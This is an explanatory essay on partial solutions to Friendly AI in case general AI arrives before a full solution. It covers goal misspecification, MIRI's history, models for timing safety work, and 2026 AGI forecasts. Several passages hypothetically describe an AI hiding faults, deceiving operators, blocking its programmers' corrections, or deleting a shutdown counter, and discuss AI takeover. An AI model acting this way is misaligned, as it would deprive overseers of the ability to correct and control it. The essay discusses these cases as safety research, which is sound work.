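# Partial solutions to Friendly AI in case general AI arrives early

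## What Friendly AI requires and what a partial solution leaves out

Friendly AI is the older name for the problem of building an artificial general intelligence whose goals are good for people and stay good as the system grows more capable. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who explained it at length in 2001. Nobody has solved the problem, and developers may build artificial general intelligence before anybody does. Partial solutions, sometimes called half-solutions, are methods that would lower the risk in that case without solving the problem fully.

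An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers draw the line in different places. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts it at the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kind of tests that psychologists give people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition affects when AGI counts as having arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the well-educated-adult test requires a system to match people across the whole range of abilities, and that the systems in its sources from 2024 and 2025 failed because they were bad at storing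 long-term memories, although they did very well on knowledge. A system could fail for that reason and still be capable enough to do great harm, so the safety problem exists whether or not researchers agree on a definition.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendliness as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, including AIs far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky ruled out methods that depend on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, since those would work for a while and then fail completely. He also wanted designers to prepare for the worst case, in which the AI improves itself within hours or weeks and the first version must contain no unrecoverable error. He reasoned that a bridge that can carry tanks can also carry a minivan, but not every bridge that carries a minivan can carry tanks. In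 keeping with this strict standard, a full solution is a method that would make an AGI safe and beneficial at any level of capability and give good grounds for believing that it had.

### The four parts of the problem

A full solution has to accomplish four things:

- choose goals that are good for people
- get those goals into the system
- keep them stable while the system learns and changes itself
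- establish that all of this has worked

Yudkowsky divided the problem a little differently, into the content of Friendliness (making a given decision correctly), its acquisition (being able to learn what is Friendly) and its structure (wanting to learn it). He thought that acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but that only structure was specific to Friendly AI, because any AI clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. He was fairly relaxed about content. He assumed provisionally that a Friendly AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings, and he expected a well-built AI to repair mistakes in the details.

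Getting a goal into a machine is hard because good behaviour is compatible with many different goals. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed strategy with three outsiders, and MIRI published an edited transcript. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is at first too weak to separate making people happy from making them smile. The programmers watch it produce happiness ten thousand times and conclude that it pursues happiness, when its goal is smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them and nobody is any happier. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought its model of the world must be very brittle, since making people smile takes detailed knowledge of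 what makes them happy. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference and that the programmers were the ones who had misunderstood. His reply is sound in that knowing what happiness is gives a system no reason to pursue it. But it does not establish how often real training would produce so crude a goal, and in MIRI's summary of the conversation Steinhardt and Amodei still find this class of failure implausible.

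A wrong goal would matter much less if people could simply correct it, but an AI that ranks its actions by how well they serve its present goal will rank correction the same way. Suppose the smile-maximising AI predicts a billion smiling faces if its programmers leave it alone, and a million if they change its goal to happiness. Allowing the change would mean 999 million fewer smiles, so the AI would prefer to hide the fault or block the programmers, even if it had no fear of death or hostility to people. MIRI wrote in its 2014 research agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators. This argument assumes that the AI treats its present goal as final. Yudkowsky proposed instead to build an AI that is uncertain about its goals and takes its programmers' statements as evidence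 about them. Such an AI would treat a correction as information, at least for as long as it believed that the programmers usually know better.

Friendly AI also requires goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky expects 10 percent of the work to go into the rule by which the AI arrives at its goals, and 90 percent into building everything else so that the rule survives self-improvement. This is partly because errors compound. For illustration, if each self-modification carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals, they would survive a thousand modifications with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, and ten thousand with a probability below one in twenty thousand. Yudkowsky wanted a core process of self-modification that does not add a fresh chance of error at every step. Steinhardt asked why goals should be any more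 fragile than beliefs if the AI infers both from evidence. Yudkowsky answered that reality corrects beliefs. An AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, which its intact parts can detect, but if a tenth of its goals change, there is no failed prediction from which the other nine tenths could detect the change.

Friendly AI also requires a way to know whether a solution has worked. The obvious method is to test the system many times. Yudkowsky accepted that a thousand successful trials would justify trusting the next one if it came from the same distribution, but he worried that a system that had become far more capable would face a different distribution. Steinhardt thought this worry was overstated, because the world changes all the time and an AI that could not cope with change would break down long before it became powerful. His argument is a reason to expect capable systems to have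 robust skills, but a weaker reason to expect them to have robust goals, since the smile-maximiser adapts very well to new circumstances and still pursues the wrong goal.

### From Friendly AI to alignment

According to a recollection in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's researchers still wrote "Friendly AI" in their drafts of 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. In December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the finished document, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Who coined the term is less clear. The same recollection credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with suggesting it to MIRI, but Russell said he did not coin it when asked at an event. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to an essay Russell wrote in November 2014 and dates its wider use to 2018.

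Alignment now usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. This is narrower than Friendly AI, because an AGI perfectly aligned with a tyrant's goals would not be Friendly. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes calling the technical task "aimability" and the choice of good goals "goalcraft", and observes that nearly all technical alignment work concerns aimability.

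AI systems have also changed since Yudkowsky wrote. He had in mind an AI with an explicit goal system that programmers would design by hand and the AI could read and revise. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which developers train by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings, a little at a time, so that the network's outputs score better. Shah and colleagues limit their approach to systems of this kind. Developers don't write a goal into such a network, and they can't find out which goal it has by reading its code. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that an AGI trained like the most capable models of that time could learn to deceive people because deception earns a higher score, could acquire goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and could look aligned when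 it is not. Their argument describes how ordinary training might lead to the wrong goal, which the smiling-faces example did not.

The change may help in one respect, because an AI that cannot read its own goal system would have difficulty rewriting or defending it. For this reason, Yudkowsky listed neural networks that are opaque to themselves among the easy assumptions. How much this helps is doubtful, since an AI that helps train its successor can alter the successor's goals without reading its own.

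### What a partial solution leaves unsolved

A partial solution lowers the risk from an AGI but leaves at least one of the four parts undone. The clearest way to describe a partial solution is to name the parts it leaves out.

An AI that reliably does what its operators ask will do something terrible if they ask for it, so building one leaves the problem of choosing goals unsolved.

Other designs try to limit the harm a wrong goal would cause, and leave open how to give the system the right one. Taylor (2016) describes research on AI systems that avoid large side effects even when their objective is somewhat wrong, an approach called error tolerance. Such an AI might still pursue smiles, but it would cause little damage.

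Shah and colleagues' approach covers training, monitoring and restrictions on access, but not stability. They explicitly leave goal drift, the gradual change of a system's goals, to future work. Their safeguards could hold on the day of release and still give little assurance about the same system after a year of further learning.

Finally, developers might train a model on examples of conduct that people approve of and release it once it passes every test. Its goals could be exactly right, but the developers would not know that, because a model that had only learned what testers like to see would also pass.

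Proposals for partial solutions are as old as the demanding standard for Friendly AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky recommended that any self-improving AI, however primitive, carry a counter of its own improvements. If a normal day brings 1,000 improvements and the counter reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, the software alerts the programmers, saves the AI's state and shuts it down. The check has to run at every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. He called this a "makeshift safeguard" and acknowledged its gaps. The counter would miss an AI that makes a few very good improvements, and an AI that understood its own code might remove the counter, perhaps taking it for a bug. The counter gives people a chance to catch up while the AI is still simple enough to be stopped, but it does nothing to make the AI's goals good. Yudkowsky thought that chance was worth some ordinary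 programming.

### Two ways for AGI to arrive early

AGI arrives early if somebody builds it before a full solution to Friendly AI is ready, whatever the date. AGI in 2060 would be early if a full solution needs another forty years of research, while AGI in 2035 would not be early if the solution needs only five. So people who think AGI is far off can still have reason to care about partial solutions, if they think a full solution is even further off.

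AGI coming soon and the full solution coming late call for different work. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble present systems, and a safeguard will be useful only if developers can add it to them quickly. Shah and colleagues, who find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, want their measures to be "anytime" for this reason, meaning that developers should be able to apply them whenever the need arises, whatever state the research is in. They add that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. If AGI is decades away and the full solution is very hard, researchers have time to develop new designs and test them properly, and less reason to tie their work to present systems.

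Critics of MIRI's early strategy had the second kind of lateness in mind. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI is the Singularity Institute, MIRI's former name) argues that other groups would probably build AGI before the institute finished a provably friendly one, so the institute should develop stopgaps in parallel with the theory. In the 2013 conversation, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested leaving many of the hardest problems until better AI tools could help with them. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that by the time the tools were much better there might be no time left to use them, and that tools good enough to help might not be safe. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an early list of open problems in AI strategy, similarly asks which problems people must solve and which they can have an AI solve.

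Anyone choosing or funding work on partial solutions must first decide whether early arrival is likely enough, and preparing for it effective enough, to justify taking people away from the full solution. The next question is whether a partial solution can provide any safety, which some researchers deny. If some can, there must be a way to distinguish them from those that are useless or make matters worse. These questions should be settled before comparing the candidates: limits on an AGI's task, knowledge or effort, designs that contain the damage from wrong goals, safeguards that fit today's models, and the transfer of the remaining research to AI systems. The last decision is how to divide money and people among these candidates without knowing when AGI will arrive, and therefore how long the work can continue.

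## Deciding whether early arrival deserves the effort

A scenario can deserve work even if it probably won't happen. The value of preparing for it is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a unit of work improves the outcome if AGI does arrive at that time. Suppose a year of research would lower the risk three times as much if AGI came in 2030 as if it came in 2060. Then a researcher choosing between the two should prepare for 2030 if it is more than a third as likely as 2060.

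The published calculations group scenarios by when AGI arrives rather than by whether a full solution exists by then. Date is a fair substitute because the sooner AGI arrives, the less likely a full solution is to be ready.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that safety researchers might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, although he considered those scenarios relatively unlikely. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but extra safety work has diminishing returns, so one more year of research will add little if AGI comes late and many people have worked on safety by then. It will add more if AGI comes soon, because few people will have worked on safety and only those working now can contribute.

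He compared two cases: S, in which AGI arrives within 20 years, and L, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value v of a little extra work on either case X is

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p is the probability of facing that case and m is the probability that the extra work solves the problem. To estimate m, he assumed that people have very little idea how hard the problem is. It might as easily take 100 researcher-years as 1,000 or 10,000. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the total, and the contribution of one more year is proportional to one divided by the total. This gives

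v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here r is the total relevant work each problem will have received by the time someone needs the answer. The factor n is the relevance of work done now, which is lower when the scenario is too far off to foresee clearly.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were that AGI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AGI later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that the later case would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon case came out about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. Individual answers varied widely, with estimates of the last ratio alone running from 1.4 to 30. The product is 0.12 if every estimate is taken at the end least favourable to the soon case, and 153 at the most favourable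 end.

This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe that, so he also tried the opposite extreme, in which the total work on each problem grows exponentially and a 1 percent boost today leaves the total 1 percent higher for ever. Under logarithmic returns a 1 percent boost is worth the same at any date. All that matters then, apart from the probabilities, is how large a percentage one more year represents, and that depends on h, the work people have already done:

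v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so here the later case comes out ahead by a factor of about 1.5. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. He also concluded that work on late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more work, whereas work on early arrival has to be useful directly.

Both models leave out the possibility that AGI takes longer than 70 years, and both assume that the difficulty of the two problems is about equally uncertain. The second simplification is fairly harmless, because the answer changes only by a factor of two if one problem's difficulty might span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three. The assumption of logarithmic returns matters much more, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different curve could substantially change his conclusions.

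### A worked example

Suppose early arrival has a 10 percent chance and the problem will have received 500 researcher-years of work by then. Late arrival has a 90 percent chance and the problem will have received 20,000. If present work is equally relevant to both, the value of one more year is proportional to

- early: 0.10 / 500 = 0.0002
- late: 0.90 / 20,000 = 0.000045

A year of work on the early case is therefore worth about 4.4 times as much as a year on the late case, because late arrival is nine times as likely but gets forty times as much work. The two would be worth the same if p, the probability of early arrival, satisfied p/500 = (1 − p)/20,000, which gives p = 1/41, or about 2.4 percent.

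Changing one input at a time shows how far each can move before the answer reverses.

| Input | Value in the example | Late arrival wins if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival | 10% | below 2.4% |
| Total work on early arrival | 500 researcher-years | above about 2,200 |
| Total work on late arrival | 20,000 researcher-years | below 4,500 |
| Relevance of present work to the early case, relative to the late case | 1 | below about 0.23 |
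| Years of later work that one year spent now on the late case produces | 1 | above 4.4 |

None of these reversals requires an outlandish assumption. The last is probably the easiest to reach, since a year spent teaching students or raising money could well lead to five years of later research.

Uncertainty about the totals strengthens the case for preparing for early arrival, because an extra year of work does the most good when few others have worked on the problem. If the early total is equally likely to be 100 or 900 researcher-years, its average is still 500, but the average of 1/100 and 1/900 is about 0.0056, which is 2.8 times as large as 1/500.

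The result is more sensitive to the shape of the returns. Suppose the chance of success rises with the square root of total work, so that returns diminish more gently. The value of one more year is then proportional to the probability divided by the square root of the total. That gives 0.0045 for the early case and 0.0064 for the late one, so an extra year is worth more in the late case. The gap is much larger if safety has a threshold. If nothing short of 5,000 researcher-years achieves anything, the 501st year achieves nothing, and adding it in the early case is worthless however likely early arrival is. The argument for working on early arrival therefore depends on a small field being able to finish something useful in a short time, which might be possible for a partial solution but almost certainly isn't for a full one.

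### Reasons to work on later arrival instead

A year before Cotton-Barratt's paper, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recommended in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people spend the next decade mostly working out what to do, improving their own abilities and building up the field, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. Research done far ahead of a danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness. It may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or duplicate what somebody would have done later anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately as if done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done immediately. He suggested that an hour of movement-building could produce a hundred hours of later work.

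With a factor of ten in the worked example, a year of recruitment for the late case is worth 0.00045, more than twice the value of a year of early-case research. But nearsightedness itself is a poor argument against preparing for early arrival. It is a reason not to do technical work now for AGI in 2060, because there will be time to do that work better later. If AGI comes in 2030, the work can't wait until 2040. Ord also relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left his recruits about 25 years to become useful.

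Ord mentioned one reason to begin research early even if general AI is far off. Some problems have serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before it, as with the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. He was less certain of this factor than of the others because he didn't know how many years ahead such work would have to start.

Funders can also save their money and let it grow. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), a self-described rough research note, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10 to 25 percent a year. From 2027 to 2035, those rates would multiply resources by 2.1 to 6. The upper figure is enough to reverse the result of the worked example, if each dollar is still as useful when it is spent.

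Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It accepts that 2027 is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. But it adds that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, which may depend on the date. Simpler calculations leave this out. Two contributors each estimated the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they don't then go wrong in reflecting on those values or bargaining over them.

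| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| The other's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are low mainly because a sudden breakthrough makes it easier to seize power. The 2045 figures are low mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to control the technology by then. (The four factors behind the 0.14 multiply to 0.16, which makes the disadvantage of 2045 somewhat smaller.) On these figures, and leaving aside how likely each date is, somebody should prepare for 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 29 or 54 percent more with a 2027 arrival. In the worked example, this correction cuts the advantage of early work from 4.4 to 3.4 or 2.9, so early work is still the better choice.

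Forethought gives different advice to different groups. It thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have enough extra effect to justify aiming at the shorter dates. It advises funders to focus more on 2035, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. It thinks people who want to improve the future in worlds without an AI takeover, for example by preventing coups, should mostly plan for dates more than ten years away, because that work matters only if people first survive, which looks more likely on slower schedules. Partial solutions to Friendly AI aim to prevent AI takeover, so the note is more favourable to preparing for early arrival than its title suggests. The contributors put little trust in the figures and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short schedule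 first.

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues more broadly for slow work. He thinks that AGI probably still needs new ideas about intelligence, which come one after another and which extra computing power does little to speed up. He also thinks that nobody has a workable method of alignment, so if AGI came within five years, it would kill everyone whatever researchers did in the meantime. In his view, people who can't help in that world should work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years. Even if the consensus about dates were right, he expects that it would lead people to distribute their effort badly. Each funder would fund the top few projects on the same list, all of which help within ten years. Projects that would help in thirty years would get nothing, so people would stop proposing them.

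His point about funders fits Cotton-Barratt's model well, since it amounts to claiming that r(L) may be much smaller than people assume. In the worked example, the answer reverses once the late total falls below 4,500. His pessimism about the next five years amounts to setting the leverage of early work at zero, because he treats alignment as a high-threshold problem. If some partial solution would lower the risk by even a few percentage points, that part of his argument fails, but his point about funders still stands.

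Ord later reached a similar view about slow projects in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). His median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science, is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have any effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If the book was several times better than the writer's next-best project, it is still the better choice. Ord wants governments and academics to hedge much more against early arrival, but he suspects that specialists may already be betting on it rather than just hedging.

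Fear of looking foolish distorts these choices in both directions. Cotton-Barratt observed that if AI has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, preparing for it will look silly in most of the other 99 percent of cases, so too few people will want to do it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord said that people avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work obsolete. He pointed out that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

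### How quickly to spend

For a funder the same question takes the form of a spending rate. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. One funder holds all the money and each year chooses how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Whatever is left earns a return. In its simplest version, with research only, the model has three parts:

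- money M changes at the rate rM − x, where r is the rate of return and x is spending
- research R grows at the rate x^η, where η is below 1
- the funder maximises the sum over all dates of the probability that AGI arrives then times the probability that it goes well, which is an S-shaped function of R

One best guess for η, the exponent relating a year's spending to the new research it produces, is 0.3. Doubling a year's spending then buys only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much new research. A funder who saves everything for a final rush therefore gets very little research for the money, so even a patient funder should begin early.

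Cook and Corlouer tentatively recommend that funders spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimate that funders were spending no more than 3 percent when they wrote. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best annual rate for the 2020s is about 25 percent if safety is easy and 35 percent if it is hard. With a median of 2050, it is about 15 percent if safety is easy and between 5 and 9 percent if it is hard. Greater difficulty therefore raises the best rate when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is further off. When time is short and the problem is hard, a funder has to spend nearly everything to reach the steep part of the S-curve at all, but with decades available it is better to save first.

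In the model, a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for a later date. Saving makes sense only if the chance of success is low now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, and if other existential risks are small and influence stays cheap or doesn't matter much. If research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays fast or is getting expensive, a funder who expects AGI late may still do well to spend as if it were coming soon. Keeping some money in reserve is useful in every case. When a clear warning came a year before AGI and the funder could spend a fifth of the money in that year, the model's measure of success rose by 56 percent.

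The direction of this advice is more believable than the percentages. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs, and sometimes no more. One input, the money available, was out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer set it at 4 billion dollars, assuming that roughly 15 percent of the effective altruism community's estimated 32.3 billion was meant for work on AGI risk. More than half of that total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in the model a poorer funder should save more. They think the model's biggest weakness is that it hardly accounts for research funded by others, which matters most if AGI is far off. The dates also need updating, because a median AGI forecast of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, and the nearest equivalent in late 2026 is a median of 2034.

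### Small probabilities and huge stakes

A familiar objection to multiplying probability by value is that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction might seem to outweigh every ordinary good. Any far-fetched story about a big enough disaster could then justify spending all the money on preventing it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

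The size of the disaster has little effect on whether to prepare for early or late arrival, because the stakes are roughly the same in both cases and cancel out. Even if extinction were a thousand times worse, the ratio would still be 4.4. If the chance of early arrival were one in a thousand, the formula would value a year of early work at only a twenty-fifth of a year of late work, however bad the disaster.

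The formula can overvalue scenarios that have received almost no work. If a scenario has a one in ten thousand chance and people have spent a single researcher-year on it, its value is 0.0001 divided by 1, or 0.0001, which is twice the value for late arrival. As past work approaches zero, the value goes to infinity. This is an artefact of the logarithm, since the first few months of work on an unstudied problem don't have unlimited value. Neglect can multiply the importance of a plausible scenario, but it shouldn't be the only reason to work on one.

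The objection is stronger against doing any work on AGI at all, because the stakes don't cancel out in that comparison. Whether it succeeds depends on the odds. If each tenfold increase in work raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, then in the worked example one extra researcher-year on the early case has about one chance in 115,000 of making the difference, and a team of ten working for five years has about one in 2,400. These odds are small because each contributor is a small part of a large effort. The same is true of one nurse in a vaccination campaign, and nobody considers the nurse's work a Pascal's mugging. It makes more sense to look at the effort as a whole. Going from 50 to 500 researcher-years adds 10 percentage points in a scenario that has a 10 percent chance of happening, so the whole effort has one chance in a hundred of being decisive.

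At odds like these, the reasoning is ordinary. Ord compares a minister who ignores early AI to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord also points out, in Wiblin's summary, that a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused, even without counting people not yet born.

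The objection does apply once the probability is so small that no evidence bears on it. People can use trends and past forecasts to argue about whether AGI has a 5 or a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030, but nobody can produce evidence that a chance is one in a billion rather than one in a trillion. At that point, the decision depends entirely on how large the stakes are assumed to be. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. One in a million for the effort as a whole would be a cautious threshold, and the probability of early arrival is about ten thousand times higher.

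### What the forecasts of 2026 imply

Estimating the probability of early arrival requires both a forecast of AGI and a guess about when a full solution will be ready. The slowest of the prominent forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters put the median at 2047. With a range this wide, the probability of early arrival depends heavily on when a full solution is ready.

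Multiplying these figures, which is only approximately right for group medians, gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Early arrival therefore has about a 20 percent chance if a full solution is ready in 2039, but is more likely than not, even by this panel's estimates, if the solution takes until 2065.

Under the institute's demanding definition, the system has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that falls short of this could be dangerous years earlier. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three well-known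 AI benchmarks. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AGI much sooner. It focuses on an earlier milestone, the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier still.

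In that update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. His inputs rest partly on surveys of AI company employees, who may well overestimate how much the tools help them. Brendan, another forecaster, gives an automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down would expect later arrival. An automated coder isn't an AGI. Ord reads Kokotajlo's published distribution as giving a 28 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually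 all cognitive tasks before the present US presidential term ends in January 2029.

Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, fall between the two. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer recorded its median forecast for AGI as 2040. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system.

If returns to work are logarithmic and early arrival has probability p, the next year of work should go to the early case as long as the late case will receive more than (1 − p)/p times as much total work as the early case.

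| Forecast | Chance of AGI by the date | Ratio of late to early work above which early arrival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, five years from March 2026 | 20% | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2039 | 20% | 4 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reads him, January 2029 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Metaculus, October 2032 | 50% | 1 |

This counts the worlds in which AGI never comes as late arrival, which tilts the result slightly against early work. The experts' 20 percent is the hardest test for early work, since their early case runs for thirteen years and the field will do much work in that time. If the total grows at a steady rate and late arrival means 2050, the better choice depends on the growth rate. At 25 percent a year, the late case will have received about 12 times as much work as the early one, and preparing for early arrival is easily the better choice. At 10 percent, it will have received only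 2.9 times as much, and preparing for late arrival is better. The two are about equal at 13 percent. On the Metaculus median, preparing for early arrival is better whenever the late case gets even slightly more relevant work than the early one. It nearly always will, unless AGI changes so much in the meantime that present work becomes useless.

None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. But every chance in the table is at least eight times the 2.4 percent at which the worked example reverses. An error of a few years in the date matters less than how much work is already going into each case, and there is less evidence about that work than about the dates. Ord suspects that safety specialists have focused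 too much on early arrival, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything that people are working on. A funder could learn more by counting researchers and projects than by commissioning another forecast.

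## Whether part of a solution gives any safety

Preparing for general AI to arrive early makes sense only if a partial solution provides some safety. In early 2013, Yudkowsky came close to denying that it could. He was replying to Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who wanted MIRI to develop stopgaps alongside its theory.

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, Fox and Sotala put their case as a bet. If a fully safe design had only a 10 percent chance of success, they would rather pursue a design that was 40 percent safe and had a 40 percent chance of success. The chances of a safe outcome are

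- fully safe design: 0.10 × 1.00 = 10%
- imperfect design: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

The answer reverses if the imperfect design has less than a 25 percent chance of being safe, because 0.40 × 0.25 is 10 percent. Fox and Sotala conceded that the bet might be a mistake if imperfect designs had a 99 percent chance of immediate disaster, but they thought that an intuitive "99 percent" usually means about 70. At a 70 percent chance of disaster, the imperfect design still wins by 12 percent to 10. At 99 percent, its chance of a safe outcome falls to 0.4 percent. The choice therefore depends on whether the pessimists' confidence is justified, which this calculation can't establish.

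If separate teams worked on the two designs, and the imperfect one was needed only when the other failed, the chance of a safe outcome would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24 percent. If one team divided its time and halved both chances of success, the total would be 12.6 percent, less than the 16 percent from working on the imperfect design alone. Working on both therefore makes sense when different people do the two jobs, or when more effort on one of them would add little. Fox and Sotala thought the people building AGI might be better placed to develop the stopgaps, which would leave the institute free to work on theory.

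They also argued, without relying on the percentages, that even a provably safe design would need stopgaps, because its proof or software could contain a mistake. A cryptography research assistant who commented on the post remembered a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Someone from the institute agreed that nobody could prove Friendliness with 100 percent certainty. The dispute is therefore about whether any designs fall between nearly certain success and nearly certain failure.

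### Why small errors might add up to certain failure

Yudkowsky replied that Fox and Sotala had misdescribed him as holding out for perfection. He said he was trying to get the probability of failure below 1, and knew of no way to do that without solving certain hard problems.

He had two objections to the 40 percent. The first was that people who are content with such a number stop thinking before they find the flaw that would lower it to zero. He had met many people who thought their ideas had a 40 percent chance of working, and he was sure the true chance was zero. This is a fair warning about estimates made in ignorance, but it also applies to his own zero, since nobody had built the kind of system he was judging. His main reason for the zero was his second objection.

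That objection was the compounding of errors over many self-modifications, of which he imagined a billion. If each carries an independent chance e of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive n modifications with probability

(1 − e)^n

which is close to exp(−en) when e is small.

| Number of modifications | Survival if e is one in a million | Survival if e is one in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
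| 100,000 | 90% | 99.999% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99.99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | 90% |

With a billion modifications, the chance of survival is between 10 and 90 percent only if the error rate e is between about 1 in 10 billion and 23 in 10 billion. At higher error rates the chance is below 10 percent, and at lower ones it is above 90 percent. If a designer knew only that e was between one in a thousand and one in a trillion, and considered every power of ten in that span equally likely, the probability that e fell in the middle range would be about 15 percent. The narrowness of that range is the best reason to think that safety is all or nothing.

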